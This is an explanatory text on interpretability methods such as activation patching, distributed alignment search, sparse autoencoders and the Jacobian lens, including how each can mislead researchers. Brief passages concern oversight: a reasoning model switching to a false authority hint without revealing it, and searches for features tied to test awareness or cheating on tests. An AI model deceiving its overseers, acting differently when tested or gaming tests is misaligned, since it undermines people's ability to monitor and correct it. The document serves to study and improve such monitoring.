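Restoring a component also restores the effects of everything that came before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and promotes "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron recovers "Prize" because its clean activation already reflects both steps, so a researcher would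 find the neuron and miss the head.

The same applies to the residual stream at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL. A clean state there contains everything earlier layers added at that position, so its large effect could mark where information has accumulated rather than where the model retrieved it. Meng and colleagues' test with corrupted MLP outputs partly addresses this problem. Path patching is more precise. The researcher lets a patched activation affect only one chosen later component, which can distinguish a component that affects the output directly from one that works through another.

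In real models, the second input to an OR gate may become active only when the first one fails. When researchers ablated a name mover head in GPT-2 small, backup heads that normally contribute little made up for part of the loss, a kind of self-repair also called the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which this compensation offset about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would reduce the difference by only 0.6, so the head would look less than a third as important as it was. Ablating the backups at the same time would reveal more of the head's contribution, but the researcher has to find them first.

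### Tracing with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every site. Testing each MLP neuron of Llama 3.1 8B at one token position would take 458,752 runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass. A backward pass, which is also used in training, calculates how a small change in each number inside the network would affect the output.

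Let M be the output metric, a an activation in the corrupted run, and δ the difference between its clean and corrupted values. Then

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) is the slope of M at the corrupted activation, so the estimate assumes the slope stays the same up to the clean value. Suppose a is a single number that rises from 1 (corrupted) to 3 (clean), and M = a². The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, which gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect.

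In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with actual patching in five families of models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 42–69% of the range of true effects on factual recall, and 7–44% on two other tasks, name completion and comparing numbers. They corrupted the factual prompts with a random token, so errors might differ for more natural replacements.

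Such errors can change which components a researcher investigates. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect on name completion but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who used the approximation to shortlist 20 heads would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that caused the error (r = 0.04), so inspecting the neuron doesn't reveal whether its estimate is reliable. They instead calculate the next term in the approximation,

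½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example, H is 2 and this term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which raises the estimate to the correct value of 8. The correction takes one additional backward pass.

| Model and task | Attribution patching error (%) | After one correction (%) | After five smaller corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, name completion | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
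| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well for Llama on name completion but barely helps on factual recall, the kind of task for which Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. For Pythia, a single correction made the estimates much worse because the change in activations was too large for the approximation.

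A correction that is large relative to the original estimate can also be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The GPT-2 head that fell to 27th place had a ratio of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Attribution patching is still a practical way to screen a large model if researchers use actual patching to check doubtful components as well as highly ranked ones.

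### A search that found no stable site

Patching may also fail to locate a behaviour that is easy to observe. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some prompts included a false hint that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. On 48 of 398 questions, the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the professor's answer when the hint was included.

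To find where the hint took effect, Li and colleagues copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They measured restoration as

R = (m patched − m hinted) / (m clean − m hinted),

where m is the score of the correct answer minus that of the hinted one. For comparison, they did the same on questions where the hint had not changed the model's answer. A site that carries the professor's influence should show more restoration when the model had switched.

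They ran seven tests. The first four used different positions and different ways of choosing layers, and none found greater restoration for switched questions than for controls. The fifth scanned six layers and the last 24 token positions, and found sites where the switched questions showed more restoration. But it searched 144 sites using only 33 switched questions and 33 controls, so some sites would probably look promising by chance. The sixth test patched the selected sites together, and the seventh chose sites on some questions and tested them on others. In both, the switched questions showed less restoration than the controls.

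Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model has a mechanism for deferring to authority. The influence might be spread across many sites, or their methods might have missed it. All seven tests restored clean activations, so they could have missed a site that works only in combination with others, like one input to an AND gate. The negative differences also do not necessarily mean that a site had less influence, because Li and colleagues limited R to values between 0 and 1, and its denominator varied between the two groups.

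## Can an intervention create the effect it reports?

Patching a whole activation can show that an MLP block matters, but not which direction inside it carries the relevant information. Researchers therefore also patch single directions. Let h be the activation in the run they want to change, h′ the activation at the same site in another run, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

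h + (v · h′ − v · h)v.

This replaces the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If v carries test awareness, patching that part from a test prompt into an ordinary one should make the model behave as it does in tests. But the behaviour can also change when v carries nothing that the model normally uses.

### A three-unit network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It turns x into three activations, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds up the results:

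0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x.

Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected because its weight is zero. Unit 2 is connected but dormant because its activation is always zero. Only Unit 3 contributes to the output. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Intervention | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
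| Patch unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along the sum of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and are the same in unit 2, but the patch adds 2 to both units. Unit 2 now has a value that no input could give it, and its weight of 2 turns the added 2 into the missing 4. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v carries x just as unit 3 does.

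Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but an output of 768 entries, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space are disconnected. Many disconnected directions still vary with the input and could combine with a dormant one.

### Directions trained to succeed

A researcher is unlikely to pick such a direction by accident, but a search that rewards successful patches can find one. The best-known search of this kind is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023.

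The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might follow. For "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the algorithm could note whether the repeated name came first or second, then answer with the other name. The researcher takes two sentences and works out what the algorithm would answer for the first if it had the name position from the second. DAS then patches from the second sentence into the first and adjusts the patched direction to minimise

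−Σ log p(the algorithm's answer | the patched run).

In its general form, DAS keeps the network's parameters fixed, learns a rotation of activation space, and swaps one or more of the rotated coordinates. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new input pairs on which the patched network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS directions for name position at the last token in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, one in the MLP neurons and one in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP block contributes little to the task. They measured how much each patch lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names. A 100% drop means that the model no longer prefers the correct name on average, and a negative figure means that its preference grew.

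| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching all the MLP neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction among them removed almost half the preference for it. Makelov and colleagues used several checks to diagnose the illusion:

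- They patched the whole component for comparison.
- They split the direction into connected and disconnected parts, then patched along the connected part alone. The MLP direction lost most of its effect.
- They compared how much the two parts vary across prompts. In the MLP direction, the disconnected part separated the two name orders much better.
- They looked at what the MLP block added to the residual stream. Its output barely distinguished the two name orders before the patch but did so strongly afterwards.
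- They tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, to rule out overfitting.

The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing did not place them. Makelov and colleagues found that ROME's edits in layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL were nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the rewrite score dropped below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that may never have stored the fact.

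### Illusion or discovery?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how a network represents information, and argue that even a correct direction would fail the test for connected parts.

Their example is unit 3 of the toy network. The direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because the changes to units 2 and 3 cancel in the output. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues first rescale the remainder to length 1. With that step, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. The illusory direction passes too, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, so the toy network is too simple to show whether the test works. In GPT-2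 small, the test gave clearly different results for the two learned directions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, it falls by about half when the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

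Their case is weaker for the experiments on facts, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

Patching the whole MLP block can't distinguish between a block that contains nothing relevant and one that contains two meaningful directions that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their best evidence is that they could find an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Such a direction may be a real fact about the network's geometry, as Wu and colleagues say, and might even be useful for steering. But if it exists with random weights, finding it can't show that the block learned to carry name position.

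The two groups also agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues' own DAS directions had an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, but 4% among that layer's MLP neurons.

### Larger than the whole

Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and w the gradient of the output measure. For small changes,

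effect of patching the whole activation ≈ w · Δ

effect of patching along d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ).

The effects of directions at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and patching only along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching only along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion again, with Δ as the disconnected direction and w as the dormant one.

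If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1 / cos θ).

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. They then changed only the loss, so that it rewarded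 matching the effect of replacing the prompt instead of ever larger effects. Starting from the same directions, DAS then produced effects that differed from that target by a median of 3.0%.

In one example from earlier in the network, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to judge a film review containing "I cherished it" as "great" or "terrible". Patching the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 had 0.09 times the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching only the DAS direction had 0.86 times the effect. Freezing the attention weights after the patch reduced the DAS effect to 0.09 as well. The learned direction had worked mainly by changing how much later layers attended to different positions, including the verb itself.

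Across six small models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of those DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

This matters for benchmarks that rank methods by the size of their effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-activation patching. But DAS's median advantage in selectivity, the control-task measure also used for probes, disappears at seven of the nine model sizes. Benchmarks that count correct answers give the same score to any two interventions that get every answer right, so they can hide the difference.

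If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the network does not produce that full effect through the site when the whole activation changes. This does not prove that the direction is wrong. An equal effect does not prove that the direction is right either, because the illusory direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as patching all three units.

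### Maps that fit almost any network

DAS normally allows only a rotation of activation space. A researcher who suspects a nonlinear representation could instead transform the activation with an invertible neural network, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and transform it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, if there is no limit on the transformation, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it.

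The most important assumptions are that every input produces a different activation and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map could identify the input from its activation and choose a new activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. A match between the network and the algorithm would therefore not show how the network normally reaches its answer. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has enough units in the right order to represent the algorithm's steps.

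The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find one that works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the name-completion task. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples even when the models had random parameters. They also worked well on the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training. A linear map approached that accuracy only at the end of training.

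Flexible maps can also erase evidence about location. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but flexible maps worked almost perfectly at all three. Flexible maps failed to align one algorithm with the network, so "almost any" describes the experiments better than "any". Accuracy for that algorithm stayed around 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their map.

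Overly strong probes have the same problem, and adding an intervention does not solve it, because the map can learn the task and supply the answer through the patch. Restricting the map to rotations helps, but rotations can miss nonlinear representations, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's results show that the measured effect of even one direction can be inflated.

### Controls for a manufactured effect

| Control | Sign of a manufactured effect | What the control can miss |
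|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole activation at the same site | The learned direction has a larger effect, or has one where the whole activation has none | Parts that cancel out, or an illusion no larger than the real effect |
| Patch only the connected part | Most of the effect disappears | Cases where no direction is fully disconnected |
| Repeat the search with random parameters | The search still succeeds | A real mechanism that the trained network also has |
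| Test on new names and templates | The effect disappears | A push towards the desired answer that works on every input |
| Trace what writes to the direction and what reads it | The network's normal computation does not write to it | Components that the researcher does not know about |

Testing on held-out examples is necessary but doesn't rule out an inflated effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on new templates for the two-name version of name completion, in all 13 cases its effect was still larger than that of replacing the prompt.

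The whole-activation patch should come first because it requires no training and gives a reference for the size of the effect. But researchers also need to trace a direction's connections to establish that it belongs to the network's normal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues did this for their residual-stream direction. The heads known to signal name position write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for two random directions.

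## How is a broad recording made, and what does it cost?

A researcher must name a property before training a probe or running distributed alignment search. With a broad recording, the researcher can first store the activations and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them, then choose which properties to study.

### Sites and text

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) recorded Llama 3.1 8B at all 32 layers. In each layer, they trained dictionaries on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. They also trained a variant called a transcoder on the inputs and outputs of each MLP block. They trained each of these four types in two sizes, with 32,768 and 131,072 features, for a total of 256 dictionaries across the model.

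In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did much the same for two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. Their main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though they expect many of the features to overlap.

The text should be varied, because an SAE can learn only from the activations that the text produces in the model. Llama Scope uses a sample of SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and scientific papers, with each document cut to 1,024 tokens. Both teams left out the activations at the special markers for the start and end of a document. They shuffled the rest, because activations from the same document tend to be similar and would make the training data repetitive. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled about a million activations at a time. They suspect that shuffling more thoroughly would make little difference,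 but they didn't check.

### Storing the activations

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 entries of 2 bytes each, so it takes up 8,192 bytes for each token and layer. A token of English text is about four characters, or 4 bytes, so recording the stream at all 32 layers produces about 65,000 times as much data as the text.

| What the researcher records | Bytes per token | A billion tokens |
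|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 8,192 | 8.2 TB |
| Residual stream, all 32 layers | 262,144 | 262 TB |
| Residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, all layers | 786,432 | 786 TB |
| MLP neurons, all layers | 917,504 | 918 TB |

Real projects use more than a billion tokens. For Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored every entry in 4 bytes. Recording one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes (110 TB) for 8 billion tokens. The paper puts the total storage for the project at about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes), roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia. The project also used about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B.

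Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It reports about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as the original, and over a trillion trained parameters across all the tools.

A researcher could avoid storing activations by streaming them straight into training and then discarding them, but would have to run the model again to try another dictionary size. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Streaming makes more sense for a team that is short of disk space or already knows which settings it will use.

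Reading the data back can also be a bottleneck. An SAE has so few layers that each training step is very short, and training just one on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte of data per second. Lieberum and colleagues therefore had several training jobs share the activations that each server read from disk.

### Capture across several chips

The largest open models do not fit on a single graphics processor (GPU). Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on groups of eight GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of the model's weights and computes part of a layer's output, so activations copied before the GPUs combine these parts would be incomplete. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results and added the MLP output,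 when each GPU had the complete vector.

The software must also track which token each activation belongs to. To keep the GPUs busy, it joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long list, and it splits long documents into pieces that pass through the model at different times. Goodfire saved a document identifier and a position with every activation, then used them to reassemble the documents. Without accurate records, a feature could seem to fire on tokens that had nothing to do with it.

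Processing existing text is much faster than generating new text because the model can handle many tokens at once. To save more time, Goodfire first copied the activations to a spare area of GPU memory, then moved them to disk in the background while the model kept running. Goodfire reports recording 14,000 tokens per second on each group of eight GPUs. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours on one group or six hours on ten. The resulting recording covers a single layer and takes up about 33 TB after compression.

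### From an activation to features

Let x be an activation with n entries. An SAE with M features computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a list f of M feature activations. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector. M is usually several times larger than n. In the original version, training minimises

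‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second, called an L1 penalty, penalises feature activity. The researcher sets the balance between them with λ.

Suppose an activation has two entries, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has four features. For simplicity, let each feature's score be the dot product of x with the feature's direction, and let the decoder's constant be zero.

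| Feature | Direction | Score | ReLU | ReLU after subtracting 4 | Largest score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt activation | | | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) |

With ReLU alone, three features fire and the rebuilt activation is twice as large as it should be. Subtracting 4 from every score turns off features 1 and 2 but also cuts feature 3 from 5 to 1. Keeping only the largest score rebuilds the activation exactly.

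Features 1 and 2 could also rebuild x, with activations of 3 and 4. But these add up to 7, and feature 3 needs only 5, so the L1 penalty favours feature 3. The penalty also makes feature 3's activation too small. If feature 3 fires alone with activation s, the loss is (5 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the trained SAE would give 4.5 instead of 5.

The TopK variant removes this problem. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) keep the k largest scores, set the rest to zero, and train on the reconstruction error alone. The researcher chooses the number of active features instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The last column of the table shows TopK with k = 1. In Llama Scope, TopK cut the number of active features per token from about 150 to about 50 without making the rebuilt activations less accurate.

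TopK uses the same number of features for a comma as for a technical term. Gemma Scope instead uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature a threshold θᵢ. A score above θᵢ passes through unchanged and a lower one becomes zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Gemma Scope's loss replaces the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active features. With a threshold of 4.5 for every feature, JumpReLU would also rebuild (3, 4) exactly. Llama Scope combines the two methods by training with TopK and then switching to a threshold that lets k features through on average.

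Large dictionaries may contain many "dead" features, which stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE, which has 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They did this by starting with an encoder that matched the decoder, as in the four-feature example, and by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

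Even this SAE lost a good deal of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

The smaller kind of Llama Scope sparse autoencoder (SAE) has about 268 million parameters at each site, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Training the probe on one activation from each of 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 ordinary prompts requires 16 megabytes of stored data. Once trained, both tools can use activations the model already computes, but the SAE calculates 32,768 scores per activation while the probe calculates one.

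An SAE is, in a sense, a large collection of probes. Each row of its encoder is a set of weights for scoring an activation, like a linear probe's, but nobody chose what each row should detect. Researchers can download SAEs that others have already trained, whereas each new probe needs its own labelled examples.

### Labels and search

The trained features are identified only by number. To name one, a researcher reads passages where it fires. Google DeepMind gives the example of a feature that fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and on "socks" in "knock their socks off", and seems to respond to idioms. Llama Scope has about 21 million features, far too many for people to name by hand, so researchers give a language model passages with each feature's activations marked and have it write a short description. If the model read 1,000 tokens for every feature in Llama Scope, it would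 read about 21 billion tokens.

Descriptions also need testing. In a method that Bills and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4 uses only the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token of a passage. The score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. Gao and colleagues warn that this score depends too much on recall (the share of a feature's activations that the description covers) and too little on precision (the share of text matching the description on which the feature fires).

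In one reported example, a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the description "stop" scored well. If "stop" appears 1,000 times in a corpus, 100 of them in those two phrases, the description covers every activation, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 10%. Checking precision means running the predictor on a lot of text where the feature is silent, which is very expensive if the predictor is GPT-4.

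Gao and colleagues therefore tried a method that needs less compute and describes features with word patterns. It takes a passage on which a feature fires, finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation, and tests which tokens in that ending it can replace with a blank. These patterns are easy to check on large amounts of text, but they would poorly describe something as abstract as test awareness.

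To find a feature for test awareness, a researcher could search the descriptions for words like "evaluation", or run labelled prompts through the SAE and see which features separate the two groups. Gao and colleagues did the latter with 61 sets of labelled examples. For each set, they trained a tiny probe on each feature separately and kept the best one.

The feature that best matches the labels may do so by luck, so the researcher needs fresh prompts for the final test, as when choosing a probe's layer. If 32,768 features each fired at random on half of all prompts, on average one of them would match the labels of 15 prompts perfectly.

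### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one site but not how it got there. The path from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next passes through an MLP block, whose nonlinear function makes the effect of each feature depend on whatever else is active. A transcoder replaces this block with something simpler. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, train theirs with the same equations as an SAE, except that x is the input to the MLP block and the decoder has to reproduce the block's output y:

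f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ is the sparse activation function (JumpReLU in this case), and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty for active features. Some versions add a term W_skip x to ŷ to model the linear part of the block's behaviour, so the features model only the rest.

If the researcher also holds the attention weights and normalisation fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features become linear. Let dᵢ be the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream, and eⱼ the encoder weights of feature j in a later layer. At the same token position,

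direct contribution of i to j's score = fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ).

If a feature's activation is 5 and the dot product is 0.4, the feature adds 2 to the later feature's score. An attribution graph shows the features active on one prompt as points and these contributions as weighted arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", it might show a feature for the landmark raising the score of a feature for Seattle. Researchers can use the graph, like attribution patching, to choose which parts to test with interventions. A transcoder may reproduce a block's output through different steps from the block's own.

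If a model spreads one feature over several layers, separate transcoders find partial or duplicate versions of it. Cross-layer transcoders address this by letting a feature read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each pair of reading and writing layers needs its own decoder matrix, so the number of matrices grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A 32-layer model needs 528, compared with 32 for ordinary transcoders. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

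### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, a newer method, avoids the naming problem by using the model's own vocabulary as its dictionary. It estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, the Jacobian records how a small change in each of its entries would alter each entry of the final residual stream at a position t′. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and every t′ from t onwards:

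J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

To read an activation h, they calculate

softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h)),

where norm is the model's usual final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns its last residual stream into a score for each token. The output is a ranked list of words. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the older logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Benz and colleagues used that approach to follow "Germany" through GPT-2 XL.

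In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number appeared in the output. The researchers also asked the model to think of a sport, then swapped the activation's "Soccer" and "Rugby" components, and the model said "Rugby" instead of "Soccer". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. Some success was likely because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's words, so the swaps mainly confirm that this average is accurate enough to work in particular cases.

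The lens needs no stored activations, but setting it up takes a lot of computation. Each backward pass gives one row of J(ℓ) for every layer. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix has 4,096 rows, so 1,000 prompts would take about 4.1 million backward passes. The finished matrices for 32 layers would take up about 1.1 gigabytes. *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* reports that monitoring with the lens and a small dictionary adds almost no computation while a model generates text.

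The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. This may be because early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or because errors accumulate as the calculation works backwards through the network. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. Its version of the lens treats some normalisation and nonlinear factors as constants in the backward pass. At "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", this version listed "basketball" at layer 4, while the original did so only at layer 20. The change did not help in the smallest models and helped most in the largest one tested, which has 284 billion parameters.

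Averaging adds another source of error, because the original lens gives every token position the same weight, including those with very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, cluster the activations at each layer and calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster. They combine these Jacobians using learned weights, mostly to discard the clusters that give poor word lists. Their J++ lens also includes the modified backward pass and a filter for spurious words. They report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

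The original Jacobian lens does not always improve on the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared them on two small models, and the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in one and at 22 of 23 in the other. The benefit may depend on model size, since the original paper tested much larger models, though even there its researchers found the logit lens quite useful.

### Choices behind "everything"

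Llama Scope covers every layer of its model, but few of the web pages and books in its corpus are likely to resemble a safety test. If such text is rare, a feature for test awareness would barely reduce the training loss, and the SAE may not learn one. McDougall and colleagues used somewhat more relevant text to adapt their SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma 3. They trained the SAEs further on the models' own replies to prompts from two public chat collections. A researcher could also add test prompts, but would then be choosing a target in advance, as with a probe.

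A larger dictionary can include features for rarer properties, but a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee more useful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but would reveal no structure in the activations.

The best number of active features depends on the researcher's goal. In GPT-2 small, allowing more active features made it easier, up to a point, to find one that matched a known property, but it also made the features harder to describe with word patterns.

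*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active per token, for finding features connected to a behaviour. It suggests that users may prefer dictionaries of about 16,000 features for attribution graphs, because the computation needed to trace connections grows quickly with the size of both the dictionary and the model.

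## How does broad recording mislead?

Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 65,536 features and wants to find the ones related to cheating on tests. The researcher notes which tests the model cheated on and compares each feature's activations on those tests with its activations on the rest. Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability that an unrelated feature would show at least as large a difference by chance. A threshold of p < 0.001 sounds strict, but if none of the features is related to cheating, about

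65,536 × 0.001 ≈ 66

of them will pass anyway. When the researcher reads the passages that activate these 66 features most strongly, some will probably seem to have something to do with cheating.

### Correcting for the size of the search

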